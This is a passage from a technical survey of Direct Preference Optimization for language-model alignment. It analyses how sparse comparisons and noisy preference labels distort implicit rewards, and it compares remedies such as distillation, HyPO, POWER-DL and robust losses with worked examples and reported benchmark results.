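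Whether IPO produces a better policy than DPO depends on the data. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, trained versions of Llama 3 8B with both methods and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. After training on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, the win rate was 20.1% with IPO and 18.5% with DPO. After training on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, it was 10.6% with IPO and 22.5% with DPO.

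### Different policies with the same loss

Because the margin has no limit, chosen responses can also become rare. Fisch and colleagues analyse a case where no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. They prove that the DPO loss approaches its minimum as the rejected responses' total probability approaches zero, provided every chosen response keeps some probability above zero. The policy can therefore put nearly all its probability on responses that appear nowhere in the data.

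Consider one prompt with three possible responses and β = 1. Raters have compared two of them once and never seen the third. The table shows the reference policy and three policies that DPO training might produce:

| Policy | Probability: chosen | rejected | uncompared | Implicit reward: chosen | rejected | uncompared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Displaced | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.9596 | −2.30 | −6.91 | 1.57 |
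| Third response fixed | 0.792 | 0.008 | 0.2 | 0.68 | −3.92 | 0 |
| Separate scores | 0.943 | 0.009 | 0.047 | 0.86 | −3.75 | −1.44 |

All three trained policies make the chosen response about 100 times as probable as the rejected one, so each has a margin of 4.6, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.01. But the displaced policy writes the chosen response only a tenth as often as the reference policy did, and gives the highest implicit reward to the response that nobody judged. That response could be excellent, dangerous or gibberish. Training loss, mean margin and implicit reward accuracy on the training pair are the same for all three policies, so the problem would not show up in any of them.

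Training may not find a displaced solution even when one exists. The bottom row shows what gradient descent does if each response has its own score and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Training raises the chosen response's score, lowers the rejected one's and doesn't change the uncompared one's, so the chosen response gains probability. Displacement requires training to change the uncompared response's score too, which can easily happen in a language model because all responses share parameters.

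Fisch and colleagues illustrate this with a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed probability regardless of context. Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cake", "was", "very", "good" and "bad", all equally probable at first. The chosen response is "the cake was very good" and the rejected one is "the cake was very bad". The four shared words cancel out of the margin, so DPO only raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad". As "good" becomes more probable, the four shared words become less so, and because the chosen response contains all four, its own probability can eventually fall.

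At β = 0.1, the probability of the chosen response rises slightly at first, but by the time the margin reaches 1, it is about 71,000 times lower than at the start. At that point, the model writes "good good good good good" 88% of the time. Fisch and colleagues prove that, in general, probability moves to sequences made up only of the words that most distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. They also prove that an upper limit on the chosen response's probability falls throughout training, which is compatible with the small initial rise.

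A real language model uses context, so it is much less likely to repeat one word. Still, the example suggests why displacement may be worse for pairs with similar wording, in which most of the chosen response contributes nothing to the margin. Fisch and colleagues cite related findings from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin and colleagues, 2024). Early stopping only partly solves this, because the right time to stop differs between pairs. By the time DPO has learned from pairs with very different responses, it may already have damaged the responses in pairs where the two are nearly identical.

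### When falling probabilities are harmless

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data* that a fall in the probability of chosen responses is desirable when the data contain only mediocre responses and the policy can generalise from them to better ones.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, one with no examples, one with one example and one with two, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Raters compare only the first two answers, and 73% prefer the one with an example, so the ideal margin is 1. If the policy's log-ratio increases by the same amount with each example, then at β = 1 the probabilities become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both answers that raters compared lose probability to the answer with two examples.

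This is the best policy if raters would value the second example as much as the first. If they would find it tedious, the policy has moved towards an answer they dislike. The labels are the same in both cases because nobody measured this preference, so they cannot show whether the displacement is harmless.

Song and colleagues tested the favourable case in a simulation with 100 responses. Each response had 16 numerical features, and its true reward was a weighted sum of them. The 10,000 training pairs came from the first 50 responses, which didn't include the best of the 100. During training, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell while that of the best response rose, both with DPO and with reinforcement learning on a separate reward model. The 50 responses varied enough to determine all 16 weights, so the policy could learn the correct reward for a response that wasn't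 in the data.

In another simulation, Song and colleagues used 500 responses with no shared features and took all the training pairs from the first 250. DPO raised the average probability of the other 250, although the data contained no information about their quality. In the bottom row of the table above, by contrast, the uncompared response lost probability. Even without shared features, the outcome can apparently depend on how the policy is set up and trained.

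An evaluator who sees chosen responses losing probability should sample from the trained policy and have people judge the samples, to learn which responses gained probability and whether they are good. The implicit reward can't be used to judge their quality because it is high for any response that gained probability.

### Distillation and pessimism

Fisch and colleagues' remedy for unlimited margins is to give the policy a finite target. They first train an explicit reward model on the preference pairs, then train the policy to reproduce its reward differences by minimising

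([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − [r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)])²,

where r is the explicit reward and r̂ the implicit one. This is called distillation. Because the explicit model outputs finite numbers, the target margins are finite too.

Distillation partly shifts the problem to the reward model, whose loss also has no finite minimum when every pair has only one label. But developers can stop training the reward model, or regularise it, before its scores become extreme. Distillation also needs no preference labels for the pairs on which it trains the policy, so developers could include responses that raters never compared. In the three-response example, the reward model could score the uncompared response and so determine that response's implicit reward, though the score might be wrong.

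Fisch and colleagues add pessimism, choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable of several plausible reward models. They prove that this amounts to adding a penalty on KL(reference policy ‖ policy). In this direction, the divergence averages over responses from the reference policy and becomes infinite if the trained policy gives any of them zero probability. It is 3.4 for the displaced policy in the table, 1.3 for the policy with the third response fixed and 1.4 for the policy with separate scores, so the penalty discourages displacement most.

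A test of these methods used summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model trained on human preferences, whose judgements were treated as the truth. This model preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs. Each training set contained 30,000 pairs, and the share in which the longer summary won varied from 20% to 80% across the sets. When that share was 50% or less, every method that used distillation achieved a significantly higher true reward than DPO or IPO, and a pessimistic version with five reward models generally did best. Distillation from a single model did best when the share was above 60%. Adding the KL penalty to ordinary DPO had no benefit over distillation.

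The experiment's setup favoured the version with five reward models, because the developers knew that the data had a length bias and trained each model on a subset with a different amount of it. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training brought no improvement. Someone who doesn't know which bias to look for might therefore gain less from using several reward models.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where Fisch and colleagues hadn't introduced a bias, the differences between methods were small. Against the SFT model, the version with five reward models won 65.8% of comparisons and DPO won 64.2%. When distillation from a single reward model was compared directly with DPO, each won 48.2% of comparisons and the rest were ties.

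### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues describe sparse data in terms of coverage. They assume that the responses in the preference pairs come from the reference policy. Global coverage means that there is a constant C such that, for every possible policy, prompt and response,

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C.

The reference policy must give every response a probability of at least 1/C, because a policy could put all its probability on any one response. In the three-response example, C is 5. A language model that can write 10^50 different ten-token responses must give at least one of them a probability of 10^−50 or less, so its C is at least 10^50.

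Local coverage requires such a limit only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is below some value. So a response can be extremely rare under the reference policy without making the constant large, as long as none of these policies generates it often.

Song and colleagues prove that local coverage is enough for RLHF, but that DPO has no performance guarantee without global coverage. Their proof assumes, in DPO's favour, that its implicit rewards are accurate on average for responses from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy can write y₁ and y₂ but never y₃. A policy whose implicit rewards for y₁ and y₂ are both 0.1 below the true rewards still predicts preferences between them perfectly, because the two errors cancel in the margin.

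However, the policy gives y₁ and y₂ only exp(−0.1/β) times the probability that the best policy gives them, and it gives the rest to y₃. At β = 0.1 the factor is 0.37, so the policy writes y₃ 63% of the time. Because the reference policy never writes y₃, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's score under the RLHF objective is minus infinity. If the reference policy gave y₃ a probability of 10^−50 instead of zero, as a language model might, the KL divergence would be about 72.

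The same failure can't happen in RLHF if the explicit reward model's outputs stay between −R′ and R′. Moving away from the reference policy can then raise the expected reward by at most 2R′, so the best policy's KL divergence from it is at most 2R′/β. Developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, which keeps R′ finite. If the reward for y₃ were unlimited, RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO.

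When coverage is sufficient, the gap between the trained policy and the best one is at most proportional to

C_global √ε for DPO and C_local √ε for RLHF,

where ε is the mean squared error of the reward on responses from the reference policy. The local constant is never larger than the global one, but it can still be enormous. If R′ is 1 and β is 0.1, the KL limit is 20, and a policy within that limit can make one response almost 500 million times more probable. The theorem therefore supports a comparison between the two methods better than it supports confidence in either.

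Global coverage doesn't make DPO safe either. In Gopalan and colleagues' example of a restricted policy, DPO moved in the wrong direction although the reference policy covered every response. Song and colleagues' guarantee excludes such cases by assuming that the implicit reward is accurate. The guarantee also doesn't apply when the dataset is too small to include comparisons of every response the reference policy covers, as in the three-response table.

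Song and colleagues' remedy is hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds a penalty on KL(policy ‖ reference policy) to the DPO loss. HyPO estimates this penalty from unlabelled responses that the current policy generates during training. The penalty grows as soon as the policy starts generating responses that the reference policy would almost never produce, whether or not those responses appear in the preference pairs.

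They had GPT-4 compare summaries of Reddit posts with reference summaries, and also measured the KL divergence from the reference policy:

| Model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO KL | HyPO KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

These are averages of three runs. Song and colleagues also fine-tuned the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for general chat. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO still did worse than conventional RLHF on summaries, so poor control of the KL divergence probably isn't DPO's only disadvantage. Song and colleagues suggest that separate reward models may also generalise better, which would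 fit the comparisons by Lin and colleagues and Razin and colleagues.

HyPO can leave the margins infinite. A response that the policy never generates adds nothing to HyPO's penalty, KL(policy ‖ reference policy), so the rejected response's implicit reward can still fall towards minus infinity. Fisch and colleagues' penalty prevents this because it averages over the reference policy's responses rather than the trained policy's.

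### Rarely compared responses

Even when every response appears in the data, one that appears only once or twice can skew the policy. Rashidinejad and Tian call it type I reward hacking when a few unlucky labels make a poor response look good, and type II when they make a good response look poor.

Take a type I case in which response A has a true reward of 1 and response C a true reward of 0. Raters compare A with a third response, B, 999 times, but compare A with C only once. There is a 27% chance that the single rater prefers C. If that happens, DPO increases the margin between A and C in C's favour for as long as training continues. The other 999 labels determine the margin between A and B accurately, but they don't affect the margin between A and C.

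Rashidinejad and Tian prove that more data don't always solve this. They construct a problem with three responses, rewards between 0 and 1, and a best response that appears in most of the data. For any β and any dataset size from two pairs up, a policy trained with DPO, IPO or SimPO has at least a 10% chance of an expected reward more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy. The construction allows one response to remain rare however large the dataset is.

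In the type II case, the reference policy is already the best available and often writes a good response that is rare in the preference data. If that response loses its few comparisons by chance, DPO sharply lowers its probability. There is at least a 10% chance that DPO reduces the expected reward by more than 0.1.

These results are more realistic than some earlier proofs that DPO can fail. As Rashidinejad and Tian point out, the argument of Azar and colleagues requires unbounded rewards, and the one by Song and colleagues depends on events whose probability approaches zero. But the newer results still concern specially constructed problems with three responses, and don't show how often such failures occur in language models.

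POWER, the remedy for type I, chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that fits the labels reasonably well. In practice, it scores responses by their average log-probability per token, as SimPO does, and adds a term that raises the probability of chosen responses. POWER finds the best policy in the type I example if that term is strong enough, but it fails in the type II example.

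For type II, Rashidinejad and Tian add dynamic labels. Each pair's label starts at its recorded value and gradually moves towards the value at which the pair would no longer change the policy. A rare comparison has little influence at each step, so its label reaches that value before the policy has moved far. A frequent comparison moves the policy to the observed preference before its label reaches that value. The combined method is called POWER-DL.

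They tested it on versions of Llama 3 8B. The base versions learned from existing preference pairs, and the instruction-tuned version learned from pairs of its own responses, which a reward model had ranked. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Starting model and data | DPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, HelpSteer2 | 18.5% | 25.4% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| Base, UltraFeedback | 22.5% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
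| Instruction-tuned, HelpSteer2 prompts | 40.9% | 43.2% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| Instruction-tuned, UltraFeedback prompts | 44.2% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

POWER-DL had the highest win rate in every setting. Rashidinejad and Tian attribute its gains partly to better handling of rare responses, and expect larger gains for the base models because those models' training pairs came from other models. That was true for HelpSteer2, where the gain over DPO was 13 points, but not for UltraFeedback, where it was 4.5. SimPO achieved about half of the 13-point gain without protection against rare responses, so averaging over tokens or dropping the reference policy may explain part of that gain. Like SimPO, POWER-DL has no reference policy in its loss, so it doesn't fit the usual log-ratio to the labels.

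Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, deal with uncertainty more directly. They subtract a penalty κ(x, y) from each response's estimated reward, so that the policy becomes

π_robust(y | x) ∝ π_DPO(y | x) exp(−κ(x, y)/β).

The penalty comes from a graph in which each response is a point and each comparison links two points. A response with few links to the others gets a large penalty. If raters compare A with B 100 times and B with C once, C's penalty is about twice as large as A's or B's. The formula only reweights an existing DPO policy, so a developer doesn't have to retrain it.

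In a simulated grid world with safe and risky actions, the method earned an average return of 0.609, against 0.570 for DPO, and violated the safety constraints 73% less often. But the comparison graph contains little information when each prompt has only one pair of responses. Both responses then have the same penalty, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Ahmed and colleagues' theorem also requires the comparisons to connect all the responses, so it doesn't give a valid penalty for any response outside the pair.

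Their language-model experiment used a different adjustment, which gives less weight to responses to ambiguous prompts. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked 58% of pairs correctly with or without this adjustment. The 95% confidence interval started at 48%, so the test couldn't rule out random guessing. If the ambiguity score depends only on the prompt, it affects all responses to that prompt equally and can't change their order.

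### The unknown scale of each prompt

The labels also leave open how consistent raters are on different prompts. They may agree easily about which of two sums is correct but vary widely in their judgements of two poems. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, represent this by dividing the reward difference by a scale q(x) that depends on the prompt:

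P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / q(x)).

If raters prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the reward difference could be 1 with a scale of 1, or 3 with a scale of 3. Binary labels can't distinguish these cases, however many raters label the pair. DPO assumes the same scale for every prompt.

Some datasets also record how strongly the rater preferred the chosen response. Khorasani and colleagues convert this strength into a target margin t and use the loss

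−log σ([implicit margin − t] / q(x)).

They prove that the scale can remain undetermined even if the value inside σ is known for every comparison. This happens whenever each response can be given a number such that every target margin equals the difference between the numbers of the two responses compared. Such numbers always exist for a single pair. They also exist if raters prefer A to B by 1, B to C by 1 and A to C by 2, because A, B and C can be given 2, 1 and 0. If raters instead prefer A to C by only 1, no such numbers exist, and this inconsistency makes it possible to determine the scale.

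Most of the prompts in their training data have only one preference pair, so they estimate the scale with a small network that learns from all prompts together, and they limit the scale to between 0.5 and 2. To give the network implicit margins, they train five auxiliary policies, each without a different fifth of the prompts, and measure each pair's margin with the policy that wasn't trained on its prompt.

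In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was trained on HelpSteer3, which records preference strengths, and a reward model judged responses to 800 prompts. The version that learns a scale and averages log-ratios over tokens won 65.3% of comparisons with DPO, against 56.6% when the scale was fixed at 1. Without averaging over tokens, the learned scale made little difference (55.8% against 54.8%). Each method was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

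Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted scale may reflect errors in the auxiliary policies as well as disagreement between raters. The method also doesn't limit the margin, because for a pair with one label, the loss keeps falling as the implicit margin rises above t, as it does in DPO.

### Choosing which responses to compare

The most direct remedy for poor coverage is to collect better pairs. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive what DPO learns when the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, π_chosen and π_rejected. The ideal DPO policy is then

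π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) [π_chosen(y | x) / π_rejected(y | x)]^(1/β).

The implicit reward is therefore log [π_chosen(y | x) / π_rejected(y | x)], up to a constant for each prompt. A response that makes up 30% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones has an implicit reward of log 3. A response that appears only among the chosen ones has an infinite implicit reward, and the formula leaves the reward undefined for a response that appears in neither group.

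This result holds even if the Bradley–Terry model describes raters incorrectly, so it also applies to pairs that nobody judged individually. For the Olmo 3 pairs, in which the larger model's response was always the chosen one, the ideal implicit reward measures how much more likely the larger model is than the smaller one to write a given response.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. Replacing one kind of bad rejected response with another makes little difference if the chosen responses resemble neither. In their experiments, better chosen responses consistently improved DPO's results, while changing the quality of the rejected ones had little effect. When they kept the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses constant, pairs in which both responses were better gave better results.

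They also argue that DPO can't be expected to produce responses much better than the chosen ones. This follows from the formula when β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, because the ideal policy reproduces the distribution of chosen responses. At β = 0.1, however, a response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as under the reference policy becomes about 1,000 times more probable before rescaling. The policy would then concentrate on the most distinctive chosen responses, which may be better or worse than the average one.

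Another of their theorems states that DPO doesn't change the probability of a good response that is missing from the preference data. This can't be true of language models in general, because responses share parameters and their probabilities must sum to 1. In Song and colleagues' simulation, the best response gained probability even though it was missing from the data. But this required the policy to learn the value of that response's features from other responses, and a developer usually can't check in advance whether the data allow this. Adding good responses to the comparisons is safer than relying on the policy to infer their reward.

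## What random label errors do to the implicit reward

When labels flip at random, DPO's target margins for the implicit reward shrink towards zero. The margins keep their signs if fewer than half of the labels flip and each pair has many labels, but with only one label per pair, a flipped label can reverse the sign of a margin. Several modified losses preserve the order of the responses, but most of them distort the size of the margins.

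### How much the margins shrink

Let η be the share of raters who really prefer response A to response B, and let ε be the chance that a label flips. A label favours A if the rater prefers A and the label survives, or if the rater prefers B and the label flips. The share of labels favouring A is therefore

q = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η).

Since q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½), flips move every preference closer to an even split by the same proportion. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that the resulting error in DPO's predicted preferences is proportional to ε. DPO's ideal margin is the log-odds of the labels it is trained on, log [q / (1 − q)].

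Suppose 90% of raters prefer A and 20% of labels flip. Then q is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and the ideal margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Here are the ideal margins for other cases:

| True preference | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Strong preferences lose the most. At 20% flips, no ideal margin can exceed log (0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, even if every rater agrees.

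Because the margins shrink unevenly, label flips can reverse the order of responses that raters never compared directly. Suppose A's true reward is 10 higher than B's, and raters compare the two. Response C's true reward is 3 higher than B's, but the comparisons link C to B only through two other responses, in three steps of 1. With 20% of labels flipped, the learned margin between A and B is 1.39. Each step of 1 shrinks to 0.57, so the learned margin between C and B is 1.71. Even with unlimited labels for every compared pair, DPO then ranks C above A, although A's true reward is 7 higher.

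With few labels, even a direct comparison can favour the less popular response. When q is 0.74, a single label does so 26% of the time, compared with 10% without flips. The majority of three labels is wrong 17% of the time, and the majority of eleven is wrong 4% of the time. With one label per pair, a policy that fitted each pair separately would follow every wrong label.

A language model has some protection against flipped labels because it doesn't fit each pair entirely separately. A hundred pairs that each compare a polite answer with a rude one act somewhat like a hundred labels for a single pair. Flips are therefore likely to do the most harm to pairs that resemble few others.

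### Errors that depend on the responses

Flip rates can also differ between pairs and between directions. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, use the more general formula

q = (1 − ε₀)η + ε₁(1 − η),

where ε₀ is the chance that a label for A becomes a label for B, and ε₁ is the chance of the opposite error.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, which is short, to B, which is long. Raters who prefer A mistakenly mark B 40% of the time because it looks more thorough, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. Then q is 0.36, and the ideal margin is −0.58 instead of 0.41. Only 24% of the labels are wrong, but they reverse the order of A and B, and collecting more labels with the same bias would not correct it. The same bias affects every pair whose responses differ in length, so DPO can learn a general preference for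 long answers.

Errors that depend on topic can be just as harmful. An annotator who can't follow a medical argument may usually choose the more confident answer. If that answer is the worse one more than half the time, the policy learns a reversed preference on medical questions, while its accuracy on other topics hides the problem.

Liang and colleagues argue that symmetric and one-sided errors are equivalent in preference data, since swapping the positions of two responses also swaps the label. This holds for errors tied to position, such as a habit of clicking on the left, but not for errors tied to length, because swapping the positions doesn't change which response is longer.

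### Label errors and real disagreement

If 74% of labels favour A, we can't tell from the labels alone how many are mistakes. Perhaps 90% of raters prefer A and 20% of the labels were flipped, or perhaps 74% prefer A and every label is right. The correct margin is 2.20 in the first case and 1.05 in the second. A correction for 20% flips would be right in the first case, but in the second it would shrink a real minority from 26% to 10%. No correction should do this, because the reward is supposed to represent the minority's preferences too.

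Asking the same raters again might separate the two cases, though collecting labels from more raters doesn't. A rater who misclicked will probably choose differently the second time, while one with an unusual taste will probably repeat the choice. Developers can also include pairs with an indisputable answer and count the errors, though raters may make more mistakes on harder pairs. If flips are symmetric, near-unanimous pairs also give an upper bound on the flip rate. When 95% of a large number of labels agree, for example, the rate for that pair can't be much above 5%.

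Published estimates of noise often combine errors with disagreement. Liang and colleagues cite studies that found noise levels of 20–40%, but they count ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, estimate that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data are wrong. The suspect pairs they inspected included many prompts that a model should refuse, where both responses often supplied information anyway. Raters could reasonably disagree about which response is worse.

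### Corrections that use the flip rate

Write ℓ(m) for −log σ(m), the DPO loss on a pair with margin m. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, adds a little of the loss for the opposite label:

(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m).

cDPO gives a pair with one label a finite target margin of 1.39 when ε is 0.2. But when a pair has many labels, cDPO has the same effect as randomly flipping a fraction ε of them a second time. It treats an observed preference of 74% as 64%, so the ideal margin falls further, from 1.05 to 0.59.

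Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite loss instead. Their method, rDPO, uses

[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on the original labels. It is minimised when the preference probability is (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε). In the example, that is (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9, which restores the margin of 2.20.

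The developer has to know ε, and a wrong value can seriously distort the margin. If the true error rate is 20% but the developer assumes 10%, the formula gives an ideal preference of 80% and a margin of 1.39. If the developer assumes 30%, the formula gives 110%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the margin grows without limit.

The correction can also make things worse when each pair has only one label. In rDPO, a pair's weight is DPO's σ(−m) plus ε / (1 − 2ε), and the second term doesn't shrink as the margin m grows. It is 0.33 when 20% of labels are flipped and 2 when 40% are. As Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, a flipped pair therefore pushes the model harder in the wrong direction. They rely on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones, which helps only if the model averages over many similar pairs.

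They also calculate how much more data rDPO needs when labels are randomly flipped. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped, rDPO needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels to guarantee an expected reward equally close to the best policy's. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%. The theorem applies to policies whose log-probabilities are, up to normalisation, weighted sums of fixed features, and it assumes that the reference policy covers those features well.

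### Giving less weight to contradicted labels

Other methods don't require a flip rate. They treat a label as suspect, and give it less weight, if it strongly contradicts what the model has learned from the rest of the data. Ordinary DPO gives such labels the most weight.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose Dr. DPO, whose loss is

−β′ log (average of σ(m)^(1/β′) over the pairs).

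Compared with DPO, this multiplies each pair's weight by σ(m)^(1/β′), divided by the average of that quantity. A smaller β′ suppresses contradicted labels more, and the default is 1. The formula selects the weights that make the labels most probable, which is the best case for the model, although Wu and colleagues describe the method as training for the worst case among datasets close to the real one. In their example with two pairs, the pair the model already fits gets a weight of about 2 and the other gets almost zero. Distributionally robust optimisation, the theory they start from, normally puts more weight on the examples a model fits worst.

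ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, adds a bounded term to the DPO loss:

[4α / (1 + α)²] × [ℓ(m) + α σ(−m)].

ROPO's main experiments set α to 14, so the second term dominates. ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and continues training on the rest. The policy generates new responses to the prompts from the discarded pairs, and ROPO adds pairs with an original response as the chosen one and a new response as the rejected one.

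Fujisawa and colleagues wanted a loss with the redescending property, which means that the influence of a flipped pair on the trained model falls to zero as the pair becomes more extreme. Suppose someone estimates a room's temperature from twenty thermometers, and one shows 500 degrees. An average would be far too high, but a redescending estimate would ignore that reading. Their method, Hölder-DPO, minimises

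−(1 + γ) × average of σ(m)^γ + γ × average of σ(m)^(1+γ),

with γ usually set to 2.

The middle column of the table shows, for each loss, how hard a pair with a margin of −5 pushes the model relative to a pair with a margin of zero. The last column shows each loss's ideal margin when 74% of labels favour one response. If that 74% comes from a true preference of 90% and a flip rate of 20%, the correct margin is 2.20.

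| Loss | Relative push at a margin of −5 | Ideal margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.59 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.20 |
| ROPO loss, α = 14 | 0.27 | 3.3 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.03 | no limit |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.0007 | no limit |

The last two losses have no finite ideal margin because, at these settings, they weight a pair equally at margins of m and −m. The majority labels therefore outweigh the minority labels at every margin, and a majority of 51% would have the same effect as one of 99%. Symmetric flips don't change which response has the majority, so they preserve the order of the responses, but an evaluator can't use the size of these margins to estimate how many raters prefer a response.

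ROPO's bounded term has the same effect on its own. Liang and colleagues keep some of the ordinary DPO loss partly because its less extreme preferences might prevent discrimination against minorities. But at α = 14, the combined loss still turns a real majority of 60% into a predicted 88%. The theory behind Hölder-DPO also allows for little disagreement among raters, because it assumes that a model of the clean data would give flipped labels almost no probability. If raters really are split 60–40, a flipped label has a probability of 40%.

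Fujisawa and colleagues correctly say that DPO, cDPO and rDPO are not redescending. They say the same of every earlier loss they examined, including Dr. DPO, but in the gradient that Wu and colleagues derive for Dr. DPO, a pair's weight falls to zero as its margin becomes very negative.

All these methods can suppress correct labels that are merely hard to learn. For example, they might give little weight to the low-margin pairs that Qi and colleagues found useful.

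### Learning how much to trust each pair

Instead of fixing the weights with a formula, Qu and colleagues train a small network to choose them. They prove that weighted DPO recovers the clean margin if the weights g_A and g_B, for labels favouring A and B, satisfy

log (g_A / g_B) = log [η / (1 − η)] − log [q / (1 − q)].

In the running example the difference is 1.15, so labels for A need 3.2 times the weight of labels for B. Nobody knows η in practice, so the network has to estimate suitable weights from the pair's implicit margin and the sum of its two implicit rewards.

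Developers usually train such a network on a small set of pairs with trusted labels. Qu and colleagues' method, PACMR-DPO, replaces these labels with a test of whether the policy prefers the same response when a prompt is reworded. It rewords prompts by translating them from English into Chinese and back, which should preserve their meaning. It then adjusts the weights so that, after a training step, the policy's preference is the same for both versions. The test uses only pairs on which the policy is at least 60% confident.

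A policy can be consistent and still wrong. If it learned from the data to favour flattery, it may do so for both versions of a prompt, so this test seems better suited to random errors than to shared biases.

Qu and colleagues also describe two related methods. *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* learns reliability weights from preference consistency, learning difficulty and the model's confidence in generating the responses. MetaPO uses changes during training, such as those in a pair's margin. Qu and colleagues say such methods usually still need some reliable labels.

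Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, test how fragile each margin is. Their method, Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), makes a small temporary change to the policy's parameters, in the direction that most reduces the average margin of a training batch. It then measures how far each pair's margin falls, Γ, and uses the loss

−log σ(βΓ − γ),

where γ is now a target margin. A pair whose margin falls a lot gets less weight.

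Cho and colleagues report that the pairs with the least weight contained a disproportionate share of corrupted labels. The reason is unclear, because a flipped pair should tend to pull against the rest of its batch. A change that lowers the batch's average margin might therefore be expected to raise the flipped pair's margin and increase its weight. GAPO also scores responses as SimPO does, so its margins aren't DPO implicit margins.

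### How the corrections perform

Most tests start with an existing dataset and flip a known share of its labels at random. Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs ranked by a sentiment classifier. They removed pairs with nearly equal scores and flipped 40% of the remaining labels. After 1,000 training steps, the average sentiment score was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with cDPO. DPO trained on the unflipped labels also scored 0.99.

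These scores may depend heavily on details of training. Fujisawa and colleagues used nearly the same task, model and classifier, and also flipped 40% of labels. In their experiment, Hölder-DPO scored 0.94 and every alternative, including rDPO, scored lower.

Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data. They measured implicit reward accuracy on test pairs and also had GPT-4 compare the model's responses with the dataset's chosen ones:

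| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every flip rate tested. But as the flip rate rose from zero to 40%, its accuracy fell by more than 7 points while its win rate rose by 5. The accuracy and win rate of rDPO also moved in opposite directions. Measuring only implicit reward accuracy can therefore mislead researchers about how flips affect a model's writing. Flipped labels probably didn't improve Dr. DPO's responses, though, so the win rates may be too noisy for detailed comparisons.

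Liang and colleagues measured only the quality of the output. They trained Llama 2 7B to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the dataset's chosen ones. As the share of labels they flipped rose from zero to 40%, DPO's win rate fell from 56.8% to 35.2% and rDPO's from 54.8% to 46.0%, while ROPO's barely changed, from 78.8% to 79.2%. But ROPO was 22 points ahead of DPO without added flips, so much of its advantage may be unrelated to the flips.

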